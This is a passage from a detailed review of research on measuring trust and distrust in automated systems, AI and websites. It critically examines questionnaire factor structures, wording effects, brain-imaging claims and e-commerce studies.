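The one-factor model misses all three thresholds. The two-factor model fits much better with only one extra parameter, but its RMSEA of 0.103 is still well above 0.06. Scharowski and colleagues concluded that researchers should average the first five items into a distrust score and the other seven into a trust score, and never combine the two. The results support using two scores rather than one, but they don't show that two factors describe the answers well.

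The one-factor model fitted poorly even though the design favoured it. Pooling answers about good and bad systems makes trust and distrust look more like opposites, because most people will trust a car that drives safely more, and distrust it less, than a car that seems about to hit someone.

Across all responses, the trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70. This is far from the −0.95 that Jian and colleagues found for words, but random error in the answers weakens any correlation. Scharowski and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items, and the standard correction gives

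−0.70 / √(0.94 × 0.88) = −0.77

So random error explains only a small part of the gap, because trust and distrust share only about 59% of their variation even after the correction. You could make a decent guess at a person's distrust score from their trust score, but you would often be wrong.

The questionnaire's items may explain some of the remaining misfit. In the Army's full data, "dependable" and "reliable" correlated at 0.90, which makes them close to the same question, and a model with one trust factor can't easily allow for such a close pair. The familiarity item, by contrast, is too weakly related to the other trust items. Its loading was 0.49 in the study by Scharowski and colleagues, where the other trust items ranged from 0.75 to 0.96, and only 0.34 in the study by Spain and colleagues. Familiarity with a system can lead to distrust, as when a lawyer has found invented cases in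 a chatbot's drafts.

Other studies have found a better fit. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version* reports an RMSEA of 0.05 and a CFI of 0.97 for a two-factor model of the scale's Chinese translation. Both values meet the usual standards for good fit.

But as Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge, the five distrust items are also the only negatively worded ones, so the wording could still explain the split.

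### Two factors, one score

Some researchers have found two factors but kept a single total score. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) gave people short written scenarios about self-driving cars, virtual assistants and other AI applications. They found two factors in the first group of 270 people, although "I am wary of the system" belonged about equally to both. In a second group of 270, a two-factor model with that item assigned to the distrust factor had a CFI of 0.96 and an RMSEA of 0.09.

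McGrath and colleagues still considered an average of all the items a suitable measure of trust in AI. They suggested that the two factors might both reflect a broader attitude of trust, and cited the scale's high internal consistency. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this, rises towards 1 as the items correlate more strongly with one another, and theirs was 0.94.

Twelve items can have a high alpha even if they form two groups, because alpha depends on the number of items and their average correlation. The correlations in the Army's full data also imply an alpha of about 0.94, yet a single attitude could not account for even four of the items in those data.

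The suggestion of a broader attitude is harder to dismiss. Intelligence tests similarly measure verbal and numerical ability, which are distinct but related, and a general score is still useful for many purposes. A total score may be enough to compare a good system with a bad one, but it doesn't distinguish the programmer from her colleague.

McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-item version for studies that need to measure trust repeatedly without long interruptions. They chose the items that performed best statistically, which were confidence, reliability and "I can trust" the system. All three measure trust, so the short version does not measure distrust. It still predicted people's stated intentions to use a virtual assistant at least as well as the full scale did. Together with the other predictors, the short version accounted for 85% and 88% of the variation in these intentions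 in two studies, and the full version for 80% and 76%, though different people answered each version.

This result would be expected if distrust is only low trust, because the extra items would then repeat what the others already cover. It would also be expected if trust determines whether people want to use a system and distrust determines how closely they check it. The study measured only intentions to use the assistant, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

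Some newer questionnaires are designed to measure both trust and distrust. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, the two scores correlated at −0.79. That is close to the corrected figure from the video study, although the two studies differed in topic and items.

### When two trust questionnaires disagree

The factor analyses so far compare items within one questionnaire, so they can't show whether its trust score measures what other researchers mean by trust. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) examined this by comparing the Jian scale with a questionnaire that Chancey and colleagues adapted in 2017 to match Lee and See's theory of trust. The Chancey scale covers a system's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose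 (why its designers built it).

The data came from four experiments in which 129 students used a simple flight simulator. The students kept a target on course while an imperfect automated system alerted them to faults on a set of gauges, and they filled in both questionnaires more than once. Yamani and colleagues used a multilevel analysis, which separates differences between people from changes in the same person over time. Without this separation, a student who consistently gives high ratings to everything can make two items look more closely related than they are.

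The Jian scale again split into separate trust and distrust factors, and the Chancey scale split into performance, process and purpose factors. But the two questionnaires were only weakly related, largely because distrust scores predicted none of the three Chancey factors. Trust scores predicted all three, though not strongly.

The choice of questionnaire could therefore change an experiment's conclusion. In one of the four experiments, students who did three tasks at once reported more trust on the Jian scale than students who did two, while the Chancey scale showed no difference. In another, a heavier workload affected ratings on the Chancey scale but not on the Jian scale.

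Many researchers define trust as Lee and See do but measure it with the Jian scale. When they reverse-score the distrust items and add them to the trust items, the distrust items account for 30 of the 72 points between the lowest and highest possible totals. In the simulator data, scores on the distrust items were almost unrelated to the beliefs that Lee and See say trust is based on.

This result may not hold for all automation. A system that watches gauges can miss a fault, but it can hardly deceive anyone, so the students may have had little to say about whether it was deceptive. The match was much closer in the health advice study, where the study's own trust and distrust scores correlated with the Jian scale at 0.67 and −0.66 respectively, perhaps because people can more easily imagine being misled by an adviser than by a warning light.

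A report that "trust rose" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the questionnaire and explains the scoring. On the Chancey scale, trust may rise because users understand a system better. A Jian total may rise because users expect more help from the system or no longer suspect it of deceiving them.

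## Whether the second score is an artefact of wording

One factor in the Jian scale contains all the negatively worded items, and the other contains all the positively worded ones. If people respond differently to criticism and praise, whatever they think of the system, their answers will fall into two groups even if they have only one attitude. The distrust score would then be roughly a reversed trust score, as Schoorman and his co-authors suspected.

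The System Usability Scale, a popular questionnaire about how easy a product is to use, is a precedent. It was meant to measure one thing, but its favourable and unfavourable statements split into two factors. Scharowski and Perrig report that Lewis and Sauro still recommended a single score, because no theory of usability gave a reason to separate the two. Scharowski and Perrig think the Jian scale is different because there are theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. Those reasons may justify reporting two scores as a precaution, but researchers who need the theory to interpret the two factors can't also cite the factors as evidence for it.

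### How wording can produce a factor

The simplest cause of an artificial second score is careless answering. Suppose 100 people rate a good chatbot. Ninety read every statement and mark about 6 for the trust items and about 2 for the five distrust items. The other ten stop reading and mark 6 for every item. Their trust ratings match everyone else's, but their ratings on all five distrust items are much higher. The distrust items will therefore correlate strongly with one another and hardly at all with the trust items. Factor analysis will then produce a separate distrust factor, although nobody distrusts the chatbot. Scharowski and Perrig cite a finding by Schmitt and Stults that 10% of careless respondents are enough to distort a questionnaire's factors.

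The large video study probably had fewer careless respondents than that. Scharowski and colleagues included two items that told people which answer to mark, and at the end they asked everyone about the quality of their own answers. They removed six of 1,500 people for poor data quality. These checks don't catch everyone, because a person can notice an instruction and still skim the statements around it.

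Careful respondents can also give answers that researchers don't expect. A questionnaire writer can reverse "The AI-system is reliable" by using "not reliable" or "unreliable", but respondents may not read either as an exact opposite. The risk is greater when a questionnaire is used across cultures. The Jian scale doesn't contain exact opposites. Its nearest counterpart to "deceptive" is "has integrity", and a person who thinks software has no character could reasonably mark "not at all" for both.

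People without strong opinions cause a similar problem. Kam and colleagues, cited by Scharowski and Perrig, point out that such people tend to choose answers near the middle for both favourable and unfavourable statements. People with strong mixed feelings may do the same. The psychologists Priester and Petty gave the example of Hamlet, who both longs for and fears death and would probably score near the middle of an ordinary attitude scale.

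The order of the items may matter too. All five distrust items come first on the Jian scale, so people consider a system's possible faults before its merits. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original scale skews answers towards positive ratings, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. The skew may arise because people find the opening distrust items unfair and compensate. If it raised everybody's trust by the same amount, systems would look more trusted than they are, but the correlations between items would not change, so the skew could not create a second factor. A fixed order could still help to create one, because people may answer neighbouring items alike.

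Two of the items give conflicting hints about how much wording matters. "The system has integrity" concerns honesty, as "deceptive" and "underhanded" do, yet it belongs to the same factor as "reliable" and "dependable", which is what a wording effect would produce. "I am wary of the system" is as negative as the other distrust items, so a wording effect should group it with them. But in the first sample that McGrath and colleagues analysed, it loaded 0.40 on the distrust factor and 0.48 on the trust factor. People seem to have treated wariness partly as low trust, which also fits poorly with the two-dimensional view.

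### What the correlation can and cannot settle

In the video study, trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, or about −0.77 after correction for random error. Both figures combine answers about good and bad systems, which makes the correlation stronger than it would be among people judging the same system.

| Video | Average trust (standard deviation) | Average distrust (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
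| Good chatbot | 4.57 (1.27) | 2.31 (1.25) |
| Bad chatbot | 2.00 (1.24) | 4.81 (1.55) |
| Good car | 4.10 (1.34) | 2.90 (1.25) |
| Bad car | 2.06 (1.18) | 4.95 (1.26) |

These published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of the correlation among people who saw the same video. A correlation is a covariance (a measure of how far two scores move together) divided by the two standard deviations. Across all responses, the standard deviations come to about 1.71 for trust and 1.77 for distrust, so the covariance is −0.70 × 1.71 × 1.77, or −2.12. The differences between the four pairs of averages account for −1.34 of this, which leaves −0.78 within the groups. The typical standard deviations within a group are 1.26 and 1.33, so

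−0.78 / (1.26 × 1.33) ≈ −0.46

This is an approximation from rounded figures, not one that Scharowski and colleagues report. If random error is as large within the groups as overall, correcting for it gives a correlation of about −0.55. Trust and distrust would then share only about 30% of their variation among people who had watched the same system do the same thing.

The averages support treating trust and distrust as a single scale. People trusted the bad chatbot 2.57 points less than the good one and distrusted it 2.50 points more. For the cars, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05. However, the videos differed so starkly that people had good reason to change both ratings, and a subtler difference might have affected only one.

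The low correlation within groups does not settle the matter either, because wording can also weaken a correlation. Suppose that people have a single attitude, but that some of them habitually give higher ratings than others, whatever the statement. The attitude pushes trust and distrust scores in opposite directions, while the habit pushes both up or both down. If random error is set aside and the habit accounts for a share *s* of the variation in each score, then

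correlation = *s* − (1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1

If trust and distrust were a single attitude, their scores would correlate at −1 in the absence of a habit of agreeing with statements regardless of content. The correlation would weaken to about −0.77 if the habit accounted for 12% of the variance in scores, and to about −0.55 if it accounted for 23%. The usual correction for random error doesn't remove this effect, because a consistent habit makes people's answers look more reliable. A fairly modest habit could therefore produce all the apparent independence of trust and distrust. However, nobody has measured how strong the habit was in the video study, and real differences between the two attitudes would produce the same correlations.

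### Feelings

Correlations with other variables might show whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes, even if the correlation between the two can't. If they are opposite ends of a single scale, anything that correlates with trust should correlate equally strongly with distrust, but in the opposite direction.

After each video, Scharowski and colleagues had people rate how strongly they felt ten positive and ten negative emotions. They also measured situational trust, which is trust in the system in that situation.

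| | Correlation with trust | Correlation with distrust | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | 0.41 | −0.17 | 0.24 |
| Negative feelings | −0.32 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Situational trust | 0.85 | −0.78 | 0.07 |

Trust was more closely related to positive feelings, and distrust to negative ones. Scharowski and colleagues predicted this pattern from the theory that the two attitudes involve different emotions, and they take it as further support for separating them. Random error can't explain the pattern, because the distrust score is only slightly less reliable than the trust score, which would reduce a correlation of 0.41 to about 0.40.

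Someone who thinks trust and distrust are one dimension can reply that the emotion ratings have the same flaw as the Jian scale. The positive emotions are all pleasant words, the negative emotions are all unpleasant ones, and people rate both up to "extremely", as they do on the Jian scale. Someone who tends to give high ratings will therefore score higher on trust, distrust, positive feelings and negative feelings. This tendency would make both sums positive, which is what was found. The theory of separate emotions also predicts positive sums, so the results fit both explanations.

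They also fit the theory less well than they appear to. The positive scale measures how enthusiastic, active and alert people feel, whereas trust is supposed to be calm. The values in the last row are nearly equal and opposite, which suggests that the distrust score adds little when the comparison is with trust itself.

### Brain scans

Measuring brain activity seems to offer a way to avoid relying on questionnaires. Dimoka (2010), in *What Does the Brain Tell Us About Trust and Distrust?*, scanned 15 people while they judged four sellers in an online auction. She designed one seller's profile to inspire only trust, one only distrust, one both and one neither. For about 34 minutes, each person repeatedly saw a profile for three seconds, read a statement about the seller and pressed one of seven buttons to show how far they agreed. In control trials, the statement only told them which button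 to press.

Dimoka analysed activity in selected brain regions for each of the four sellers and for the control trials. She linked trust to regions such as the caudate nucleus, putamen and orbitofrontal cortex, and distrust to the amygdala and insular cortex. Researchers associate the trust regions with reward and prediction, and the distrust regions with intense emotion and fear of loss. She concluded that trust and distrust are distinct and involve different neurological processes.

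Participants in Dimoka's brain-imaging study read questionnaire items in the scanner, so wording could affect those results too. One trust item said that the seller "has the expertise to understand my needs", while the distrust items contained words like "worried", "suspect", "harmful" and "fraudulent". Reading about fraud and harm might activate brain regions involved in fear even in someone who disagreed with the statement. A fairer comparison would use equally emotional words for both attitudes.

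Inferring an attitude from an active brain region is also risky, because most regions have several functions. *The Caudate Signals Bad Reputation during Trust Decisions*, by Wardle, Fitzgerald and colleagues, linked caudate activity to partners with a bad reputation, although Dimoka had linked the same region to trust. Dimoka's sample was small, and she used a lenient statistical threshold without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the regions she identified could be false positives.

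Even if the experiment replicated perfectly, trust and distrust could still be two ends of a single scale. Different brain regions could respond to each end, just as human skin has separate receptors for warmth and cold even though temperature has only one dimension. The seller designed to inspire both trust and distrust is the most useful part of the experiment, because strong activity of both kinds would be hard to place on a single scale. But a profile with good and bad points doesn't guarantee that people felt both attitudes strongly.

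Dimoka's questionnaire data show considerable overlap between trust and distrust. In answers from 177 people, the trust items loaded between −0.64 and −0.74 on the distrust factor, compared with 0.83 to 0.92 on the trust factor.

### Shoppers with mixed feelings

If people can both trust and distrust a seller, some of them should feel torn. Moody, Lowry and Galletta (2015), in *It's Complicated*, looked for this among 521 students in the United States, 513 of whom gave usable answers. The students imagined buying a pack of batteries online and looked at screenshots of the purchase. One group saw an ordinary shop, another saw warning signs such as misspellings, a picture of the wrong product or terrible customer reviews, and a third saw a milder mixture.

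The students then rated the seller's competence, benevolence and integrity, and separately its incompetence, malevolence and deceit. They also reported how willing they were to deal with the seller and how ambivalent they felt. Moody and colleagues compared three ways of predicting willingness and ambivalence from these ratings:

- Their simplest model subtracted each negative rating from its positive counterpart, for example incompetence from competence, as if the two were opposite ends of a scale.
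- Another model kept all six ratings separate.
- The most flexible model, a polynomial regression, also included the square of each rating and the product of each pair.

For competence (C) and incompetence (I), the polynomial part of the model is

willingness = b₀ + b₁C + b₂I + b₃C² + b₄CI + b₅I²

The results form a curved surface, with C and I on the horizontal axes and willingness on the vertical axis. Researchers study its shape using response surface analysis. On a single scale, only the difference between C and I should matter, so raising both by the same amount should leave willingness unchanged.

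| Model | Variation in willingness explained | Variation in ambivalence explained |
|---|---|---|
| Differences only | 74.0% | 10.9% |
| Six separate ratings | 74.7% | 11.9% |
| Squares and products added | 76.1% | 34.2% |

Each step was a statistically significant improvement, and Moody and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are most likely separate but related. For willingness, though, the improvement is tiny, because the model that treats trust and distrust as opposites explains 97% of what the most flexible model does, with 3 predictors instead of 15. A single scale is therefore nearly as good if the only aim is to predict whether people will buy the batteries.

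The analysis of ambivalence found no evidence of a clash between trust and distrust, though the ratings overlap so much that it could have missed a real one. Ambivalence looks like better evidence for two attitudes because the flexible model explains about three times as much of it. But if ambivalence comes from a clash, the products of trust and distrust should matter most, and none of the three was statistically significant. The clearest effects came from incompetence and its square. Ambivalence was highest among students who gave middling ratings of incompetence, and lower towards both extremes. A single scale would predict this too, since people in the middle of it have the most trouble making up their minds.

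Some of the paper's more surprising claims depend on parts of the fitted surfaces that lie beyond any student's scores, where the shape can be very unreliable. For instance, Moody and colleagues interpret the surfaces for willingness using the points where they are level. This point is about 7 units from zero on the competence surface and more than 13 on the benevolence surface, but no student's score on either was much more than 2 units from zero.

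The ratings also suggest that wording had an effect, because the students' answers were grouped more by tone than by subject. Competence and incompetence should be about as close to opposites as any pair of beliefs, and Moody and colleagues assume that a buyer will settle on one or the other. Yet the two ratings correlated at only −0.64, or about −0.70 after correction for random error. Competence correlated more strongly with integrity (0.85), and incompetence with deceit (also 0.85).

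The distrust statements usually included an emotional reaction, with openings such as "I fear that", "I am troubled that" and "Sadly", while most of the trust statements were plain descriptions. A student who thought the seller was incompetent but didn't much care, because only a pack of batteries was at stake, might have disagreed with both versions.

If wording can weaken the correlation between competence and incompetence to about −0.70, the correlation of −0.77 between trust and distrust on the Jian scale is weak evidence that they are separate attitudes. Defenders of two dimensions could answer that even competence and incompetence are not strict opposites, because a seller might describe products well and pack them badly. They could also say that the grouping by tone is real, since one bad experience often affects someone's whole opinion. Ratings of deceit were 1.67 for the ordinary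 shop and 2.86 when reviews accused the seller of incompetence, as high as when reviews accused it of deceit. But the reviews alleging incompetence also lowered ratings of integrity, so they don't show distrust changing by itself.

### A test that could decide

Writing new items does not by itself solve the problem. For *Trust and Distrust Scale Development*, Rusk (2018) combined existing items with new ones and had raters sort them into categories. He concluded from the sorting that trust and distrust are separate and need separate measures. He then gave 38 items to just over 100 undergraduates and used their answers to select a final 20. The sorting has the same weakness as the word ratings behind the Jian scale, because it measures how people classify language and not their attitude to a real system. People could sort "hot" and "cold" into separate piles even though both describe temperature.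 Rusk also acknowledges that he used the same answers to find the factors and to confirm them, so his scale still needs a test on new people.

A better questionnaire would include favourable and unfavourable statements for each attitude. For a coding assistant, trust could concern how much the assistant helps, and distrust how much damage it does:

| | Favourable wording | Unfavourable wording |
|---|---|---|
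| Trust (expecting help) | "It will save me hours of work." | "It will be a waste of my time." |
| Distrust (expecting harm) | "Its code will be safe to run." | "Its code will damage my project." |

If trust and distrust are separate attitudes, answers should group by row once the unfavourable trust item and the favourable distrust item are reverse-scored. If wording causes the split, they should group by column. Both could happen to some degree, and with several statements in each cell, researchers could estimate how much of the variation comes from each. They should also randomise the order of the statements and keep the language equally emotional throughout.

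To see whether trust and distrust can change separately, the researchers could randomly give programmers one of four versions of the assistant. Each version would save either a lot of time or very little, and would either leave a serious security hole in the code or not. The crucial version saves a lot of time but leaves the hole. On the two-dimensional view, programmers who notice both the time saved and the hole should report high trust and high distrust. On the one-dimensional view, they should score near the middle on both.

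The researchers would have to keep questionnaires with high scores on both attitudes, which the cleaning rule in the Army study would have discarded. The balanced wording would help them distinguish ambivalent respondents from careless ones. An ambivalent programmer might mark 6 for the statements about saving hours of work and damaging the project, and 2 for the other two. Someone who isn't reading would mark 6 for all four, and so agree both that the assistant will save hours of work and that it will be a waste of time.

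## What builds trust and what provokes distrust in websites, workplace software and generative AI

People could trust a system for some reasons and distrust it for others, even if wording explains much of the gap between trust and distrust scores. Most research on those reasons concerns online shops, where customers may have only a few minutes to decide whether to give an unfamiliar seller their card number.

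### Hygiene and motivating attributes

Suppose an online camera shop has broken links on its payment pages. Visitors become wary and leave. Fixing the links should remove the wariness, but few people will trust a shop more because its links work, since they expect that of any shop. Free photography tips might persuade visitors that the shop knows about cameras and looks after its customers, but nobody would find a shop suspicious for not offering them.

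Ou and Sia (2009), in *To trust or to distrust, that is the question*, use the examples of working links and photography tips on a shop's website to explain why trust and distrust might need different treatment. Working links are a hygiene attribute, a basic feature that people take for granted but whose absence causes distrust. Photography tips are a motivating attribute, an extra that builds trust, though people don't distrust a shop for leaving them out.

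The terms come from the psychologist Frederick Herzberg, who proposed in 1959 that job satisfaction and dissatisfaction have different causes. EBSCO's *Two-factor theory (job satisfaction)* lists achievement, recognition and opportunities for growth among the sources of satisfaction. Company policy, working conditions and salary are among the factors it lists that can cause dissatisfaction, known as hygiene factors. According to a textbook summary from VCU Libraries, fixing a hygiene problem may relieve dissatisfaction without making anyone more satisfied. For example, repairing an office's heating will reduce complaints but won't make the work more interesting.

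Zhang and von Dran (2000), in *Satisfiers and Dissatisfiers*, applied the idea to websites, but they studied satisfaction rather than trust. *What makes websites trustworthy?* (2005) applied it to trust. One group of people helped identify 46 website features, and another group classified each as a "must have", without which they would feel distrustful, or merely "good to have". This procedure assumes much of what it should test, because people could not answer that a feature both prevents distrust and builds trust. It also relies on people to predict their own reactions.

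A single scale with a neutral middle can also explain why some attributes build trust and others provoke distrust. The two views differ mainly in what they predict when a site has both, such as a shop with excellent advice and broken payment links. On a single scale, visitors would fall somewhere in the middle, whereas on two scales they should trust the shop's advice and still worry about their money.

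### Two shops in Hong Kong

Ou and Sia tested the distinction with 324 people in Hong Kong, who visited two online shops selling cameras, MP3 players and similar products for the first time. Straight afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about the shops' features, the quality of the basics and extras, how much they trusted and distrusted the shops, and whether they intended to buy. Distrust meant suspicion that the seller had sinister motives and would harm the shopper's interests.

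The researchers then fitted a statistical model with three steps. Individual features affect people's overall ratings of the basics and the extras, those ratings affect trust and distrust, and trust and distrust affect the intention to buy. The main results were:

| Step in the model | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|
| From the rating of the basics to distrust | −0.484 |
| From the rating of the extras to trust | 0.571 |
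| From distrust to the intention to buy | −0.391 |
| From trust to the intention to buy | 0.176 |

The first coefficient means that, among people who rated the extras the same, those who rated the basics one standard deviation higher had distrust scores about half a standard deviation lower. Ratings of the extras predicted trust better than they predicted distrust. Distrust had more than twice the weight of trust in predicting whether people intended to buy.

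Ou and Sia sorted the 15 features by which of the two overall ratings they predicted:

| Class | Features |
|---|---|
| Hygiene | Technical functionality, problem-solving orientation, information quality, situational normality (the site resembles a typical shop) |
| Motivating | Willingness to customise, enjoyment, knowledge and skills provided |
| Both | Structural assurance (guarantees and other protections), ease of use, usefulness |
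| No significant effect | Consumer control, overall appearance, consumer feedback, recognition by third parties, perceived completion success |

Ou and Sia concluded that shops should prioritise features that reduce distrust. Multiplying the coefficients along each path seems to support this. A rise of one standard deviation in the rating of the basics goes with a rise of 0.19 (0.484 × 0.391) in the intention to buy through lower distrust. The same rise in the rating of the extras goes with a rise of only 0.10 (0.571 × 0.176) through higher trust. But they also found a strong link between the extras and the intention to buy that did not depend on trust, and suggested that enjoyable or customised sites encourage impulse buying. A shop might therefore gain as many sales from the extras, even if little of that gain comes through trust.

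A larger problem is that shoppers rated only two shops. Those looking at the same shop saw much the same pages, so much of the variation in their ratings must have come from differences between the shoppers. Someone who disliked a shop for any reason could have marked down its links, its information and its honesty together. The coefficient of −0.484 means that people who thought well of a shop's basics distrusted it less, but it doesn't measure how far distrust would fall if the shop improved them. To measure that, researchers have to give different people different versions of a system, as some have done with software that recommends products.

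The small number of shops also makes the null results hard to interpret. Ou and Sia were surprised that customer feedback and third-party recognition had no effect, and thought shoppers might have dismissed them as marketing. It's also possible that neither shop displayed these features prominently, and that too few shoppers noticed them for the survey to detect an effect.

### How many people both trusted and distrusted?

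Ou and Sia also divided people into those with high and low trust and those with high and low distrust. In 63.9% of cases one score was high and the other low, as a single scale would lead one to expect. In the remaining 36.1%, both were high or both were low, which the researchers took as support for their claim that trust and distrust can coexist. (The article prints 112 cases for this group, but 36.1% of 324 is 117, and 117 is also what remains after subtracting the other 207.)

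The percentage sounds impressive, but an ordinary negative correlation would produce it. Suppose that both scores follow a bell curve and that the line between high and low is at the median of each. If *r* is the correlation between trust and distrust, then

share with both high or both low = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

| Correlation between trust and distrust | Share with both high or both low |
|---|---|
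| 0 | 50% |
| −0.42 | 36% |
| −0.70 | 25% |
| −0.90 | 14% |
| −0.95 | 10% |

If trust and distrust were unrelated, half of the cases would fall into this group. The 36.1% in Hong Kong is well below that and corresponds to a correlation of about −0.42, so it shows only that trust and distrust were moderately opposed. Even if people had just one attitude, random error in the questionnaire scores would put some of them in this group. If each score had a reliability of 0.9, that error would weaken a perfect negative correlation to −0.90 and put 14% of people in the group.

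The group also combines shoppers who scored high on both trust and distrust with shoppers who scored low on both. Because the scores were split at their medians, these two subgroups must be the same size, so only about 18% of the shoppers would have had high trust and high distrust. The answers of the other 18% are not evidence that anyone feels both. Even a "high" score doesn't mean much here, because a shopper just above both medians could have been close to indifferent about the shop.

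### Stories about websites

Seckler, Heinz and colleagues (2015), in *Trust and distrust on the web*, avoided the problem of having only two sites by letting people choose their own. They asked Americans on a crowdworking platform to describe a time when a website had made them feel exceptionally trustful or exceptionally distrustful. After removing vague and off-topic answers, they had 103 stories about trust and 118 about distrust, each from a different person.

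Four researchers printed the stories on cards and sorted them by the feature that seemed to matter most. The differences were large:

| Main feature in the story | Distrust stories (118) | Trust stories (103) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 24 | 7 |
| Pop-ups and advertisements | 15 | 0 |
| Implausible promises | 15 | 0 |
| Privacy | 28 | 5 |
| Security signs, such as passwords and encryption | 4 | 22 |
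| Brand or image | 1 | 11 |
| Reviews, friends' recommendations and earlier visits | 1 | 27 |
| Usability | 7 | 10 |

Seckler and colleagues concluded that distrust comes mostly from bad graphic design and annoyances such as pop-ups, while trust comes mostly from social sources such as reviews. They also found that privacy problems caused distrust and that signs of security built trust.

Some of this contrast comes from the way people tell stories. People usually describe a fault when asked about an experience of distrust, and something notably good when asked about trust. They are unlikely to mention that a website they trusted had no pop-ups, because they wouldn't remember the absence. Asking people for such stories would therefore produce a pattern of hygiene and motivating attributes whether or not trust and distrust had different causes.

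The choice of categories also contributes to the contrast. The researchers sorted the trust and distrust stories separately, then merged the groups that seemed to match. They kept "privacy" separate from "security signs", although both concern whether a person's data and money are safe. Combined, the two categories account for 27% of the distrust stories and 26% of the trust stories, so at this broader level people seem to trust and distrust websites for the same reason. "Implausible promises" would probably not have appeared among the trust stories however they were sorted.

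The incident also happened on a first visit more often in the distrust stories (46%) than in the trust stories (25%). A first-time visitor has little to judge except a site's appearance, and can't yet have had good service from it. So the contrast between visual design and experience may partly reflect the difference between new and returning visitors. Ou and Sia similarly advise shops to get the basics right for newcomers and to offer returning customers more of the extras.

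For visual design, far more participants told stories about ugly sites than about beautiful ones. This difference is harder to attribute to memory, because people can remember a beautiful site as easily as an ugly one. One participant described a site as so cheaply made that shopping there did not feel safe.

Seckler and colleagues also had people rate the websites in their stories for honesty, benevolence and competence on a scale from 1 to 7. Trusted sites scored above 6 on all three. Distrusted sites averaged 2.5 for honesty and 2.6 for benevolence, but 3.6 for competence. When the complaint was that a company had reused or sold personal data, competence averaged 4.8, above the midpoint. These people apparently thought the company was competent but objected to what it did with the data. That fits Sitkin and Roth's view that distrust concerns motives more than skill.

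Cho's earlier study of people buying books and clothes online, *The mechanism of trust and distrust formation and their relational outcomes* (2006), also found that trust and distrust depend on different qualities of the seller. But in her results, as Seckler and colleagues summarise them, trust depended mainly on benevolence and distrust on a lack of competence. The two studies agree that trust and distrust have different causes but disagree about which causes produce which attitude, so together they give designers little guidance.

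Seckler and colleagues did not say that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. They thought the two might be the same attitude with different causes.

### The same feature in different classes

Results for individual features also differ across other studies of websites. Seckler and colleagues report that a good brand reduced distrust without affecting trust in a 2013 study by Chang and Fang, but raised trust without affecting distrust in a 2012 study of banks by Andrade and colleagues. Ease of browsing affected both trust and distrust in Ou and Sia's longer paper, *Consumer trust and distrust* (2010), only trust in Andrade and colleagues' study, and neither in Chang and Fang's. Reviews made no difference to the shoppers in Hong Kong, but in a quarter of the American trust stories, trust came from reviews or other personal or social evidence.

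Differences in method explain some of this. Andrade and colleagues measured several features with one question each, and Chang and Fang asked about security symbols from other companies, while some of the Americans were thinking of passwords and encrypted connections. But a feature may also move from one class to another in a different setting, because what people take for granted depends on what they are used to.

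In *Luxury Shopping Websites*, Thekkat and Anandkumar (2021) had 386 people use luxury shopping sites and then answer a questionnaire about three of the features that Ou and Sia had classed as hygiene attributes. Information quality and functional quality strongly affected both trust and distrust, so Thekkat and Anandkumar concluded that on luxury sites they are motivating attributes as well as hygiene attributes. The third feature, situational normality, had the opposite effect to the one in Hong Kong. The more a luxury site resembled an ordinary shop, the less people trusted it and the more they distrusted it.

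That reversal makes sense if normality matters mainly as a clue to whether a site is genuine. A camera shop that looks like other camera shops is probably genuine, but a site that sells $5,000 handbags and looks like a discount shop may be selling fakes. The study was only loosely an experiment, because people explored sites freely and the researchers did not assign them different versions of the same page. Their ratings could therefore reflect a general liking or dislike of a site, as in Hong Kong. Even so, the reversal gives designers reason to doubt that the Hong Kong classes hold everywhere.

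### Legal advice and the risk of acting on it

Most of these studies are about what causes trust and distrust. McKnight and Choudhury (2006), in *Distrust and Trust in B2C E-Commerce*, also looked closely at the effects of both. They chose a website that gives legal advice, reasoning that bad advice could harm a customer more than a bad book. Of the 571 American undergraduates who filled in their questionnaire, they kept the 405 who had answered every question and had not rushed.

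McKnight and Choudhury measured structural assurance, the belief that guarantees and other protections are in place, and its opposite, "no structural assurance". Structural assurance predicted trusting beliefs about the site much better than its opposite did (0.61 versus −0.11), while no structural assurance was the better predictor of distrusting beliefs (0.53 versus −0.22). They took this as evidence that trust and distrust have different causes.

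Their method of writing questions makes this conclusion doubtful. They negated each trust item and added an unpleasant emotion. "If I required help, LegalAdvice.com would do its best to help me" became a statement about feeling apprehensive over whether it would. They did the same with the items on structural assurance. Distrust and a lack of assurance could therefore predict each other just because both are measured with anxious wording. Moody and colleagues' study of battery shoppers had the same problem.

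The same data allow a check like the comparison of competence with incompetence among the battery shoppers. Willingness and unwillingness to buy advice correlated at −0.62, so they were less like opposites than trusting and distrusting beliefs, which correlated at −0.68.

The results for behaviour are more interesting, because some of them go against what wording would produce. If positive statements predict positive statements, a student's trust should always predict willingness better than her distrust does. That was true for willingness to follow the site's advice:

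| Stated intention | Correlation with trust | Correlation with distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice | 0.63 | −0.54 |
| Use the site | 0.65 | −0.63 |
| Share personal information | 0.41 | −0.39 |
| Buy advice | 0.34 | −0.33 |

Distrust predicted the other three intentions about as well as trust did, even though the questions were positive. McKnight and Choudhury had predicted this, arguing that distrust matters more as an action gets riskier, and that giving personal details or paying is riskier than accepting advice. This result and the one in Hong Kong, where distrust predicted buying better than trust did, suggest that shops miss useful information if they measure only trust.

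The explanation in terms of risk is less certain. The researchers did not measure how risky the students thought each action was, and following bad legal advice can do far more harm than paying for it. They point out that they collected all the data at one time, so they can't tell what caused what. A student who had already decided not to buy might have reported distrust to justify that decision.

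### Systems that people have to use

Shoppers can leave a website they distrust, but employees generally have to use the software their employer has bought. In *Trust and distrust in information systems at the workplace*, Thielsch and colleagues (2018) studied systems that supply information for decisions, such as databases of customers, products or patients. They began by interviewing 30 professionals, who described 57 times they had trusted such a system and 54 times they had distrusted one.

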